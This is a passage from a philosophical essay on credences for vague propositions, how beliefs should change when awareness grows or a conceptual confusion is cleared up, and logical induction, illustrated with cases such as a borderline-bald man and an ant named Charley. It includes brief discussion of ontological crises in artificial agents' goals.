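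Andrew Bacon, in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), also defends ordinary probabilities for vague propositions, but doesn't treat vagueness as mere ignorance. He thinks vague matters differ from precise ones in how they should affect our desires. Once all the precise facts about Jeff's hair are fixed, it would be irrational to care, for its own sake, whether he is bald. If Bacon is right, the guest and someone guessing about the coin can have the same credence of 0.5, and their states of mind differ in some other way.

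Ordinary probability gives questionable results when borderline claims are joined by "and". Suppose Jeff is also borderline tall, and the guest treats his height and his baldness as independent. If she has credence 0.5 in each, her credence that he is bald and tall must be 0.25. With five independent borderline properties, her credence that he has them all is only about 0.03. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, thinks it isn't irrational to believe such a combination about as strongly as each part. Someone who already believes in hidden lines, as an epistemicist does, can reasonably reply that Jeff is unlikely to be on the right side of all five.

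### A second kind of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer, whose theory MacFarlane is discussing, holds that we have a distinct kind of partial belief about borderline cases. *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (Wright 2006) explains that Schiffer starts from the observation that vagueness characteristically goes with partial belief, and argues that this partial belief expresses ambivalence rather than uncertainty. The guest feels drawn to both answers but doesn't think there is an unknown fact about which one is correct.

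Standard partial belief, written S below, obeys the usual rules of probability. Vague partial belief, V, follows different rules when someone is certain that the matter is indeterminate:

- V(not A) = 1 − V(A)
- V(A and B) = the smaller of V(A) and V(B)
- V(A or B) = the larger of V(A) and V(B)

The guest can therefore half-believe that Jeff is bald and tall. But the rule for "and" doesn't take into account how the two claims are related. In an example that MacFarlane adapts from Rosanna Keefe, Tek is slightly taller than Tim and both are borderline tall, so V(Tek is tall) = 0.5 and V(Tim is tall) = 0.4. The rules then give 0.4 to both "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not". The second claim should get far less, because Tek is taller.

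The two kinds of belief also fail to combine properly. Schiffer requires S(A) + S(not A) + V(A) + V(not A) to equal 1. The guest meets this requirement for "Jeff is bald" while the hat is on, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. Suppose she has the same four numbers for "Jeff is tall". MacFarlane works out from Schiffer's examples how to calculate the numbers for "Jeff is bald and tall":

- S(bald and tall) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
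- S(not both) = 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36
- V(bald and tall) = 0.25
- V(not both) = 0.25

These add up to 0.95, and those in MacFarlane's own counterexample add up to 0.97. He still finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling, but without a consistent set of rules we can't use it to predict what the guest will infer.

### Credences that sum to less than 1

Field uses a single kind of belief and changes one of its laws. He starts with an ordinary probability function P for a language that includes "determinately", and defines the agent's actual credence Q in any sentence A as

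Q(A) = P(determinately A)

With the hat on, the guest has Q(bald) = 0.3 and Q(not bald) = 0.2. Their sum falls short of 1 by 0.5, the probability that Jeff is a borderline case. With the hat off, both credences are 0. Field uses P only as a tool for constructing Q and doesn't think it describes anything in the guest's mind.

Her credence in "Jeff is bald or Jeff is not bald" stays at 1 throughout. That sentence is a logical truth, so it is determinately true even when neither half is. She can also express her view that the matter may be indeterminate. With the hat on, her credence that Jeff is not determinately bald is 0.7, although her credence that he is not bald is only 0.2. (This assumes it is always clear whether someone is a borderline case. Field's full theory doesn't require that.)

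Field aims to explain what it is to regard a question as indeterminate without using the notion of indeterminacy. On his theory, it is to have credences in a sentence and its negation that sum to less than 1. This can make a practical difference. For example, the usual axioms of set theory rule out some answers to how many real numbers there are, but they don't settle the question. A mathematician whose credences in one of the remaining answers and its negation sum to 1 may look for evidence about it. One who thinks the question is indeterminate will regard that search as misguided, and may develop several versions of set theory with different answers.

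But it sounds odd to be certain that Jeff is either bald or not bald while giving each option a credence of 0. Field thinks it sounds odd because we assume that anyone who accepts classical logic must also accept classical probability. He has at least shown that one can consistently accept classical logic without accepting classical probability.

### Can a bookmaker exploit the guest?

The guest's credences of 0.3 and 0.2 seem to leave her open to a Dutch book. She will accept 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Jeff is bald, and 20 cents for one that pays $1 if he isn't. If exactly one ticket must win, she collects 50 cents and pays out $1, so she is certain to lose 50 cents.

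However, if neither ticket wins in a borderline case, she keeps the 50 cents, so her loss is no longer certain. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) shows that the argument for the probability axioms has counterparts in various non-classical logics, and *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) explains the general pattern. We first ask how confident someone who knew everything should be in a sentence that is true, false or borderline. A person then avoids a guaranteed loss if her credence in each sentence is the average of these ideal credences across the possible situations, weighted by her credence in each situation.

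Milne's *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* uses a similar idea for bets that depend on intermediate truth values. In Milne's formula, someone who pays a price p per dollar for a bet on A with stake S gains (v(A) − p) × S, where v(A) is the truth value of A. The guest's prices therefore depend on what the tickets pay in a borderline case.

| What each $1 ticket pays if Jeff is borderline | Price for "bald" | Price for "not bald" | Total |
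| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| 50 cents | $0.55 | $0.45 | $1.00 |
| $1 | $0.80 | $0.70 | $1.50 |
| The buyer's money back | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.00 |

The first row matches Field's numbers, and the third gives a total above 1, as with Sam and Sal's combined credences. None of these pairs of prices guarantees a loss under its own terms. But the guest's opinion of Jeff's hair is the same in every row, so we can't use the Dutch book argument to determine which row contains her real credences. In *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) doubt more generally that the usual notions of a bet and a Dutch book are much use outside classical logic. Field can answer the charge of incoherence, but he needs another argument to show that 0 is the right credence once the hat is off.

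### Sets of credences

Another option is to replace the guest's single credence function with a set of them. Some Bayesians do this for ordinary ignorance. For Keynes's urn, which holds an unknown mixture of balls, the credences in the set form an interval. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, distinguishes two reasons someone might give an interval. She might have an exact credence but be unable to report it exactly, or the credence itself might be indeterminate. He compares indeterminate credences to clouds, which have no sharp edges. But an interval from 0.7 to 0.9 does have sharp edges, and a person who can't say whether her credence in rain is 0.8 or 0.81 usually can't say exactly where the interval ends either. Lyon therefore treats sets of credence functions as useful but imperfect models of vague credences. His point is about vagueness in the credence, which can occur even when the proposition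 is precise, such as that at least 5 millimetres of rain will fall tomorrow.

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) uses sets of credences for propositions that are themselves indeterminate. A sharpening is a way of drawing a precise line for a word that fits everything we have settled about it. With the hat off, the guest's credence that Jeff is bald is 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on others. The set contains only these two values because Jeff is not half-bald on any sharpening.

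You can know that a question is indeterminate and still have a single precise credence in an answer. Williams imagines a word "hails" that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". Before a fair toss, your credence that the coin will land hails should be 0.5, since it is 0.5 on both sharpenings of the word, even though you know it will be indeterminate whether the coin landed hails.

The model in Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), *A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs*, can distinguish the guest, who knows all about Jeff's hair, from someone who knows nothing about it. It gives probabilities to "true", "borderline" and "false", and defines a lower belief, the probability that a sentence is true, and an upper belief, the probability that it isn't false. The guest's values are 0.3 and 0.8 with the hat on. With it off, the guest is certain that the case is borderline,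 so the values are 0 and 1. Someone who has no idea and gives each status a probability of one third has values of 1/3 and 2/3.

### Indeterminate states of mind

*Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) makes a more radical proposal about the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Some philosophers respond by changing classical logic so that the liar sentence gets some status other than plain truth or falsity. Caie argues that they should give the same status to the claim that a rational person believes the liar sentence, and he extends this to credences.

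The argument depends on similar paradoxes about belief. Suppose a perfectly self-aware woman considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believes it, she can tell that it is false. If she doesn't, she can tell that it is true and that she is failing to believe it. Either way, she seems to break a plausible rule of rationality. Caie's solution preserves such rules by allowing classical logic to fail for claims about what she believes.

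If we extend this idea to Jeff, it is indeterminate whether the barber believes that Jeff is bald, and no particular credence is definitely the barber's. Having a set of credences, by contrast, is a definite state. Indeterminate belief seems more plausible if a person's beliefs work like a map of the possibilities than if they are separate sentences stored in the head, and Caie thinks his view may be incompatible with the stored-sentence picture. The paradoxes of belief give a good reason to consider his view, but Jeff's case gives a weaker one, because the barber's belief that Jeff is a borderline case seems definite.

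### Acting when the facts run out

A theory of these credences should also help people decide what to do. Williams uses a case from Peter van Inwagen in which a man called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, and a man called Omega comes out. It is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself, and can give up a party now to make Omega rich. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

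| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing one of −40, so he should invest. But if his survival is indeterminate, Williams doesn't average the payoffs. Investing is best on one sharpening and refusing on the other, and a rule called Caprice permits either choice. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, which tells Alpha to choose at random, investing with a probability equal to the proportion of sharpenings that favour it.

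On Williams's view, if Alpha is Omega on half the sharpenings, he should refuse to invest half the time. This holds even if the value of investing and surviving rises from 100 to 1,000, because the reward doesn't change which sharpenings make him Omega. Someone who treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty would find this very strange. Williams argues that if Alpha always invested, he would be acting as though he were Omega, and if he always refused, as though he weren't. Williams also wants to avoid a policy of investing only when the reward is large enough, because it suggests that survival comes in degrees.

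Random choices can conflict over time. Alpha might pay to help Omega in the morning and pay to undo the help in the afternoon. Williams therefore lets earlier choices constrain later ones. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to his theory and proposes alternatives on which there are no essential requirements of rationality across time.

### Degrees of truth

Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, who disagreed about whether the meaning of "extinct" could be a hidden variable, also disagree about whether truth comes in degrees. Ngo thinks "Jeff is bald" can be partly true, as can approximations, such as "the shop is 500 metres away", and sentences that are true only in some contexts. For example, if a thirsty person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, "yes" is a poor answer when the only water is in the cells of an eggplant.

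Ngo is mainly interested in whole models rather than single sentences. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. These imply that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its centre, which seems much less true because it rules out mountains. Ngo suggests judging how close the spherical model as a whole is to the truth, though he admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of this closeness.

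Wentworth objects that a single number discards the information we need. The thirsty person wants to know what the speaker meant by "water", and learning that the answer was 0.4 true would not help. For the distance to the shop, the useful number is the error in metres. Ngo largely concedes this for single sentences but not for models. The objection works well for water and distances, but less well for Jeff, who can remain a borderline case even after we fix the context.

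Abram Demski, another participant in the exchange, defends degrees of truth using the liar paradox. If a sentence has truth value v, its negation has value 1 − v. The liar sentence is equivalent to its own negation, so v = 1 − v, and its value is ½. But the values 0, ½ and 1 aren't enough for every such sentence. "This sentence is either false or half true" should be true if its value is 0 or ½, and false if its value is 1, so none of the three fits.

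Łukasiewicz logic allows every truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are continuous, so a small change in the value of a sentence never makes the value of a compound sentence jump. A continuous function from this range to itself always has a point where input and output are equal, so a sentence that describes its own truth value using these operations always has a consistent value. For example, suppose a sentence with value v describes itself as "noticeably less than fully true", and the value of that description is 10 × (1 − v), capped at 1. The sentence then has the value 10/11, or about 0.91, because 10 × (1 − 10/11) = 10/11.

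The language can't contain a predicate that applies to exactly the sentences with value 1, because this would require a jump. Demski accepts this limitation because he thinks "true" is vague in the same way as "bald". He also notes that "all" can reintroduce jumps, and that Field has a more complicated logic that prevents this. Wentworth agrees that self-reference calls for something like fuzzy truth values, but expects the result to look basically Bayesian.

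Degrees of truth differ from degrees of belief. With the hat off, the guest can be certain that "Jeff is bald" is half true. The 0.5 in her row of the first table is the truth value she expects, and it matches the epistemicist's number only by coincidence. The two would disagree about "Jeff is bald and tall", which gets 0.5 by Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" and 0.25 by ordinary probability. But Łukasiewicz's rule also caused Schiffer's trouble with Tek and Tim, so degrees of truth don't remove that problem.

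### Being clear that a matter is indeterminate

None of these theories requires the guest to be confused. She understands "bald", knows the facts about Jeff and can explain why they don't settle the question. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams observes that "it's indeterminate" is a relevant response to a question, much as "yes" and "no" are. Someone who gives that response may have no confusion left to resolve.

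Confused people often treat an indeterminate question as if it had a determinate answer. Suppose that only Ant A has eaten today. Fred's sister, who understands the situation, knows this and may conclude that it is indeterminate whether Charley has eaten. On Field's theory, she then has unusual credences, 0 in "Charley has eaten" and 0 in "Charley has not eaten". Fred, who is confused, may have an ordinary credence of 0.5 in each.

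Field gives a similar example from physics, arguing that before Newton, when nobody distinguished weight from mass, "heavier than" was indeterminate between the two. A 2-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a 1-kilogram stone on Earth but weighs only about a third as much. A modern physicist can say that it is indeterminate whether the Moon stone was "heavier" in the old sense. A scholar in 1600 who wondered which was heavier would have expected a single answer, and his credences would probably have summed to 1.

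People can also suspect that one of their own concepts is defective. Field thinks physicists have reason to suspect this of the Ricci tensor, a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravity that may make no sense at very small scales. A physicist could express the suspicion by having credence 0.45 in a sentence about the tensor and 0.45 in its negation. Unlike someone who divides her credence between interpretations, she wouldn't need to list the possible meanings. But she couldn't learn from the missing 0.1 which concepts should replace the old one.

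## How do credences change when a confusion is cleared up?

When his sister puts the two ants side by side, Fred forms opinions about Ant A and about Ant B for the first time. Conditionalization can't produce these opinions, because it only moves credence among propositions already in the algebra. If every world Fred has considered contains exactly one big ant, his credence that there is exactly one is 1 and stays at 1 however often he conditionalizes. Conditionalizing also never adds the proposition "Ant B is healthy" to the algebra.

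Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when an agent first considers a proposition. It also happens to people who aren't confused. In an example from *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a mathematician hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time and changes his methods of proof and some of his beliefs about what is true, though he hasn't learned that any particular event has occurred. Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists have many arguments for their rule about new evidence but no satisfactory account of how credences should respond to new possibilities.

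### Keeping the old ratios

In Bayesian theory, new information only shrinks the set of possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when the set grows instead, the ratios between the old credences should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the rule with a trip to the cinema. Suppose you don't know which film is showing, and you give credence 0.6 to a thriller and 0.4 to a comedy. Then you realize it could be a drama, and you give that credence 0.2. Under the rule, your credence in the thriller falls to 0.48 and your credence in the comedy to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

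| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before you think of dramas | 0.60 | 0.40 | not in the algebra |
| After you think of dramas | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| After you learn that it isn't a drama | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

A thriller is one and a half times as likely as a comedy in every row. The step from the first row to the second is conditionalization in reverse, and the step from the second to the third is ordinary conditionalization.

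Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of awareness growth "expansion". In refinement, old possibilities split instead, as when you realize that a French film could use easy or difficult French. Richard Bradley, quoted in Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), argues that finding your categories too coarse gives you no reason to change your credences in those categories.

Karni and Vierø derive their rule from preferences. They define a state as a list of what would result from each available act. Suppose a traveller can take either of two ferries, and each might arrive on time or late. There are 2² = 4 states. If she realizes that a ferry could also sink, there are 3² = 9 states, including the original four. If she instead discovers that she could take a train, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two, depending on whether the train would be late.

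They then assume that when her awareness grows, her preference between two bets stays the same if the bets differ only in the old states. This keeps the ratios between her credences in those states the same. Suppose she cares only about the expected amount and is indifferent between winning $2 in one old state and $3 in another. Her credences in those states are then in the ratio 3 to 2. If she is still indifferent after her awareness grows, the ratio hasn't changed.

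The rule also applies to possibilities that someone has considered but given credence 0. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. A doctor who gave credence 0 to a link between the bowls and the disease could never raise that credence by conditionalization. Karni and Vierø would have him lower his credence in all his other states by the same proportion and give the difference to the link.

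The rule doesn't determine how much credence a new possibility should get. In the cinema example, a credence of 0.01 or 0.9 in a drama would have satisfied it as well as 0.2 did. Economists sometimes add further conditions, such as the "wariness" condition in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), which requires giving nonzero credence to at least some of the new possibilities. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial credences either. This is a fair reply, but their theory still constrains the new credences only by keeping the ratios fixed, so it matters a great deal whether the ratios should stay fixed.

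### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson think that the ratio between your credences in two possibilities often shouldn't stay the same when you become aware of a new one. In one of their examples, your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. Your credence might be 0.8 that they are having an affair and 0.2 that they are just friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you, and your credences might change to 0.3 and 0.7. This seems rational, although the ratio has fallen from 4 to less than ½.

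A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, first adding the party while keeping the old ratio and then revising the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because you learn nothing between the two steps. They conclude that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones.

Two examples from Mahtani cause trouble even for this restricted rule. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then you realize that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realize that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. The table gives natural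 credences for both cases, assuming that each new possibility gets 0.2.

| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | – | 0.2 | Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the confusion is cleared up, the credences and logical relations are the same in both cases, but different ratios should stay the same afterwards. The landlord and Bob should remain equally likely in the shower case, as should heads and tails in the coin case. The unrestricted rule would preserve both ratios, which leaves no credence for the new possibility. The restricted rule would keep heads and the lion equally likely, because neither is compatible with Stonehenge, and would then make tails more likely than heads on a fair coin.

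The old credences alone can't determine the new ones. Mahtani suggests that you already had an attitude to the new possibility without being conscious of it. If you had never visited Bob's flat before, finding another tenant there would surprise you only mildly. If Bob and his landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well, you would be astonished. Mahtani attributes the difference to your earlier dispositions, which might even amount to a credence. If they do, ordinary conditionalization can handle at least the cases in which new evidence brings the possibility to mind.

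Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from these examples. He argues that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending credences to the new set. This seems a good approach to the two cases, because the set changes differently in each. The other tenant is an additional suspect, while Stonehenge is one way for a coin to land tails.

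Mahtani's suggestion is persuasive in the tenant and coin cases, which involve only familiar concepts. She doesn't try to apply it to childhood learning or radically new concepts, which matter most for confusion. A child who has a single concept for weight and density may have no disposition to bet on density as opposed to weight, and explaining the bet to her would mean teaching her the difference.

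### "Something I haven't thought of"

Another way to prepare for new possibilities is to include a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all the possibilities one has thought of are false. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesian theory already requires one. If the algebra contains "the book is a novel or a collection of poems", it must also contain the negation, even for someone who has never heard of short stories.

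Suppose this person has received a wrapped book as a present. When she learns about short stories, the catch-all splits and nothing else changes:

| | Novel | Poems | Short stories | Something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| After | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

de Canson thinks all awareness growth works like this. The space of possible worlds stays the same, and the person comes to distinguish between worlds that she had grouped together. Expansion then turns out to be refinement of the catch-all.

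Critics object that we have no basis for giving any particular credence to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something we haven't thought of. Suppose someone is guessing the genre of a wrapped book. To update on the fact that the parcel is thin, she would need to know how probable a thin parcel is if the book belongs to a genre she has never heard of. De Canson replies that we often know something relevant. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can reasonably expect an unknown theory to replace the present ones. Familiar hypotheses can also be hard to assess, as supersymmetry is for someone with no training in physics.

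These replies show that a credence in the catch-all can be reasonable, but it may still be of little use for prediction. The physicist can be 90% sure that the true theory is one nobody has thought of, yet have no idea what that theory implies about the next experiment. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people sometimes have credences in such hypotheses, but doubt that rationality requires everyone to have them. They also doubt that an agent can always make sense of "everything else", since this seems to require grasping the complete set of possibilities.

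A further difficulty is that Fred's case doesn't fit de Canson's account of greater discernment, although it sounds like an ideal example because he becomes able to tell two ants apart. On that account, every old proposition is equivalent to a combination of finer ones, just as "poems" would cover both prose poems and verse if the reader learned to distinguish them, but "Charley is healthy" isn't equivalent to any such combination.

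Suppose Fred does have a catch-all, with credence 0.01 that he doesn't have exactly one big ant. He gives 0.792 to worlds where there is one and it is healthy, and 0.198 to worlds where there is one and it is sick. When he sees both ants, conditionalization removes all the one-ant worlds and raises the catch-all to 1. He then has to divide that credence among the possibilities for which ants are healthy. His old odds of 4 to 1 were between worlds that he has just ruled out, so they don't determine how he should divide it.

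### Splitting Charley

Reverse Bayesianism requires at least two propositions that belong to both the old algebra and the new one. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize it to discoveries that rule out some of the old states, preserving the ratios between credences in the remaining ones. Fred's discovery rules out every state in which Charley exists, so there are no ratios to preserve.

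We could look for a successor to "Charley is healthy" among his new propositions. Take the earlier trials again, after Ant A has righted itself once and Ant B has failed once. Fred's cousin, who kept the ants apart and began with credence 0.8 that each was healthy, has these credences:

| Possible successor | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| Ant A is healthy | 0.97 |
| Ant B is healthy | 0.31 |
| Both ants are healthy | 0.30 |
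| At least one ant is healthy | 0.98 |

Fred's credence in "Charley is healthy" was 0.80, which matches none of them. No formula could turn his 0.80 into the right answers, because he would have the same credence in cases where the right answers differ. Before any trials, his credence was 0.80, and each ant should have got 0.80. After ten successes by Ant A and ten failures by Ant B, his credence would again be 0.80, though one ant would almost certainly be healthy and the other almost certainly sick.

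Fred therefore has to sort his evidence again. What he should then believe depends on what he remembers about the two trials and what his sister can tell him. Suppose he considers either ant equally likely when he has no information about which one was in a trial.

| What Fred knows about the two trials | Ant A is healthy | Ant B is healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant A succeeded and Ant B failed | 0.97 | 0.31 |
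| Each ant had one trial, but he doesn't know which succeeded | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| He doesn't know which ant was in either trial | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, each ant is equally likely to be the one that succeeded, so we average 0.97 and 0.31. In the last row, one ant may have had both trials, in which case the results cancel out and the credence is 0.80 for both ants. But a success and a failure are about twice as likely if the trials involved different ants, so that possibility gets more weight (0.68), and the resulting credence is 0.69. Fred can therefore learn something about how to sort his memories even without knowing which ant he saw.

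This calculation uses Bayes' theorem throughout. It starts from the credences Fred might have had if he had known about both ants from the beginning, rather than from his latest credences, and then takes account of everything he remembers. It also assumes that 0.8 is the right starting credence for each ant, which is reasonable if he based the figure on what he knows about ants in general. But if he chose it because Charley looked lively yesterday, it applies only to whichever ant he was looking at.

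Old results in science are sometimes easier to reassign. The Florentines' thermometer readings could be kept unchanged as temperature readings, because a thermometer responds to temperature and not to the total amount of heat. Newton's measurements of mass could count as measurements of both rest mass and relativistic mass, because the two hardly differ at ordinary speeds. Fred's notes about Charley are harder to reuse because they cover both ants and he didn't record which ant each note was about.

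### Artificial agents that change their models

Peter de Blanc studies a similar problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. De Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer make sense.

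He proposes matching the two models. The agent translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, choosing the translation that makes the models behave as similarly as possible. It then gives each new state the average value of the old states under that distribution. Suppose a robot is supposed to keep Charley fed, and gives value 1 to "Charley is fed" and 0 to "Charley is hungry". It then discovers that there are two ants. If the best translation counts "only one ant is fed" as half fed and half hungry, the robot gives that state a value of 0.5.

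This gives the robot a new goal, but its old goal may not determine whether the new one is correct. An owner who wanted no ant to go hungry might see no value in feeding only one. Credences are harder to translate than goals, because they also have to fit the evidence. The robot needs its records of which ant ate, and a translation between states can't supply them.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent's variable can be translated into the second agent's model, and prove that it is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's variable if it meets two conditions. The observable parts of the system must be independent of one another once we know the first agent's variable, and we must be able to work out that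 variable from any one part alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

For example, we can accurately estimate the temperature of a large container of gas from either half of the container. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the particles in one half from those in the other. So an agent with a quite different theory of gases that makes the same predictions would have some way of calculating temperature.

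The theorem doesn't cover Fred, because clearing up his confusion changes his predictions. After one success and one failure, he gives the next trial a 74% chance of success, whichever ant is being tested. His cousin, who knows about both ants, gives Ant A an 88% chance and Ant B a 35% chance. The theorem may be more useful for predicting which concepts won't need replacing. If a concept meets both conditions, later thinkers who make the same predictions should be able to recover it.

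A change of model can also come too late. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses AI systems that commit to a plan and later think of a possibility that would have changed it. For example, a system might commit to a bargaining strategy before thinking of some attitudes to fairness that the other party could have. The earlier it commits, the less time it has to think of them.

### Is theory-building a matter of evidence?

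Richard Ngo thinks that finding new concepts differs in kind from gathering evidence. Bayesians can measure evidence in bits. One bit rules out half of the possibilities, so twenty bits can pick out one possibility from about a million. This is useful for guessing a stranger's name, because we already know the common names and only need to eliminate most of them. But Ngo argues that if each person with a doctorate in physics had supplied just one useful bit, physicists would long ago have found a theory that combines quantum physics with general relativity. Most of their work goes into constructing theories, and he thinks Bayesian theory offers almost no guidance for this.

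A Bayesian could question the arithmetic, because a thousand physicists who learn from the same few experiments don't contribute a thousand independent bits. If the prior covers every theory one could write as a computer program, a theory that takes 10,000 bits to write may also need about 10,000 bits of evidence. On this view, the physicists may not have enough evidence yet.

Ngo has a good answer to the last point: no realistic agent can list and test all possible programs. Wentworth's defence of the Bayesian view is more modest. He agrees that Bayesian theory gives little help with finding good models, but doesn't think it hinders the search. Once people have several models, they can compare how well each predicts the data, just as they compare any other hypotheses.

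The two positions are largely compatible. Wentworth compares models that already exist, while Ngo's complaint is about the earlier work of coming up with them. In Fred's case, a model with two ants would quickly beat a model with one if he kept good records of where Charley was and when. But somebody has to think of the two-ant model first, and the records alone don't provide it.

### Deconfusion and agency

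Some AI researchers call the earlier stage deconfusion. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term in a 2018 update on its work. He used it to mean making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (quoted in LessWrong's *Deconfusion*).

The word "accidentally" fits, since confused people usually don't notice that anything is wrong. The definition suits Aristotle's concept of speed, which gives conflicting answers about Galileo's falling and sliding bodies. The definition suits Newton's concept of mass less well, because physicists used that concept for two centuries and said many sensible things. Even Fred could talk about Charley for months without sounding nonsensical to someone who had one big ant.

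The Institute's research is also the background to the dispute in *We are confused about agency* over whether researchers lack the right concepts. Cole Wyeth thinks they probably have the right concepts, and that the theory that agents maximize expected utility works well for ideal agents. One commenter replied that the theory has anomalies that are clues to a much better one. Physicists before Einstein could have pointed to many accurate equations containing space and time while still being confused about both.

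Wyeth answers that Einstein was solving a specific problem about the speed of light, and that most science outside physics doesn't advance by replacing one elegant theory with another. He doubts there is an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter points out that a good theory of limited agents should agree with the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. As Wyeth says, this constrains what such a theory could be like but doesn't show that one exists.

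The commenter who had brought up biology before Darwin also imagined a biologist just after Linnaeus, who might have been pleased with a scheme for classifying every species and had no idea how much was still missing. The commenter added that even a biologist in 1900 was confused about life, because nobody yet knew about the networks through which genes regulate one another. Wyeth takes this kind of worry seriously and asks whether, by his own standard, he would have mistaken Lamarck's account of adaptation for a well-developed theory.

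That last example seems closer to unawareness than to confusion. Biologists could learn about gene regulation and still keep most of their beliefs about livers and leaves, much as the reader who learned about short stories kept her beliefs about novels. Fred couldn't keep his beliefs about Charley that way. If a future theory of agency adds detail to words such as "goal" and "belief" but leaves most present claims about them in place, Wyeth will have been right that "confused" was the wrong word. If researchers have instead been using "goal" for two things they should have studied separately, they will have to work out which of the two each of their results was about.

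## Can logical induction model conceptual confusion?

In 2016, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction, an elegant theory of the beliefs about mathematics of an agent with limited computing power. Wyeth doubts that there is an elegant theory of such agents as a whole. Logical induction describes credences that improve through thinking alone. People often clear up a confusion by thinking, as Galileo did about speed, so the theory is a natural candidate for a model of confusion.

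### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Suppose a student wonders whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. She hasn't calculated it, so a credence of 0.1 seems sensible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this uncertainty with uncertainty about a coin toss she didn't see. She could work out the digit without observing anything new, but thinking alone won't tell her how the coin landed.

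The probability axioms don't allow her credence of 0.1, because they require logical omniscience. The digit is a 7 either in every possible world or in none, so her credence must be 1 or 0.

Philosophers and logicians have worked on this problem since at least 1950. In 1964, Haim Gaifman defined coherence for credences in the sentences of a formal language. He also proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalization should approach certainty about it. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the axioms so that an implication constrains a person's credences only once she has proved it. This leaves open what her credences should be before then. In 1983, Daniel Garber speculated that a solution would help explain how Einstein could count long-known facts about Mercury as new support for general relativity.

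Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen requirements that people have proposed for good reasoning of this kind. No method can meet them all. For example, no computable method whose credences become coherent in the limit can also meet Gaifman's requirement about generalizations. They therefore start from just two, that the method is computable and that no efficient bettor can exploit it. Ten of the others follow from these.

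### Prices, traders and proofs

Logical induction treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a credence of 0.1. Every day, the reasoner sets a price for each sentence in a formal language and must buy or sell shares at that price.

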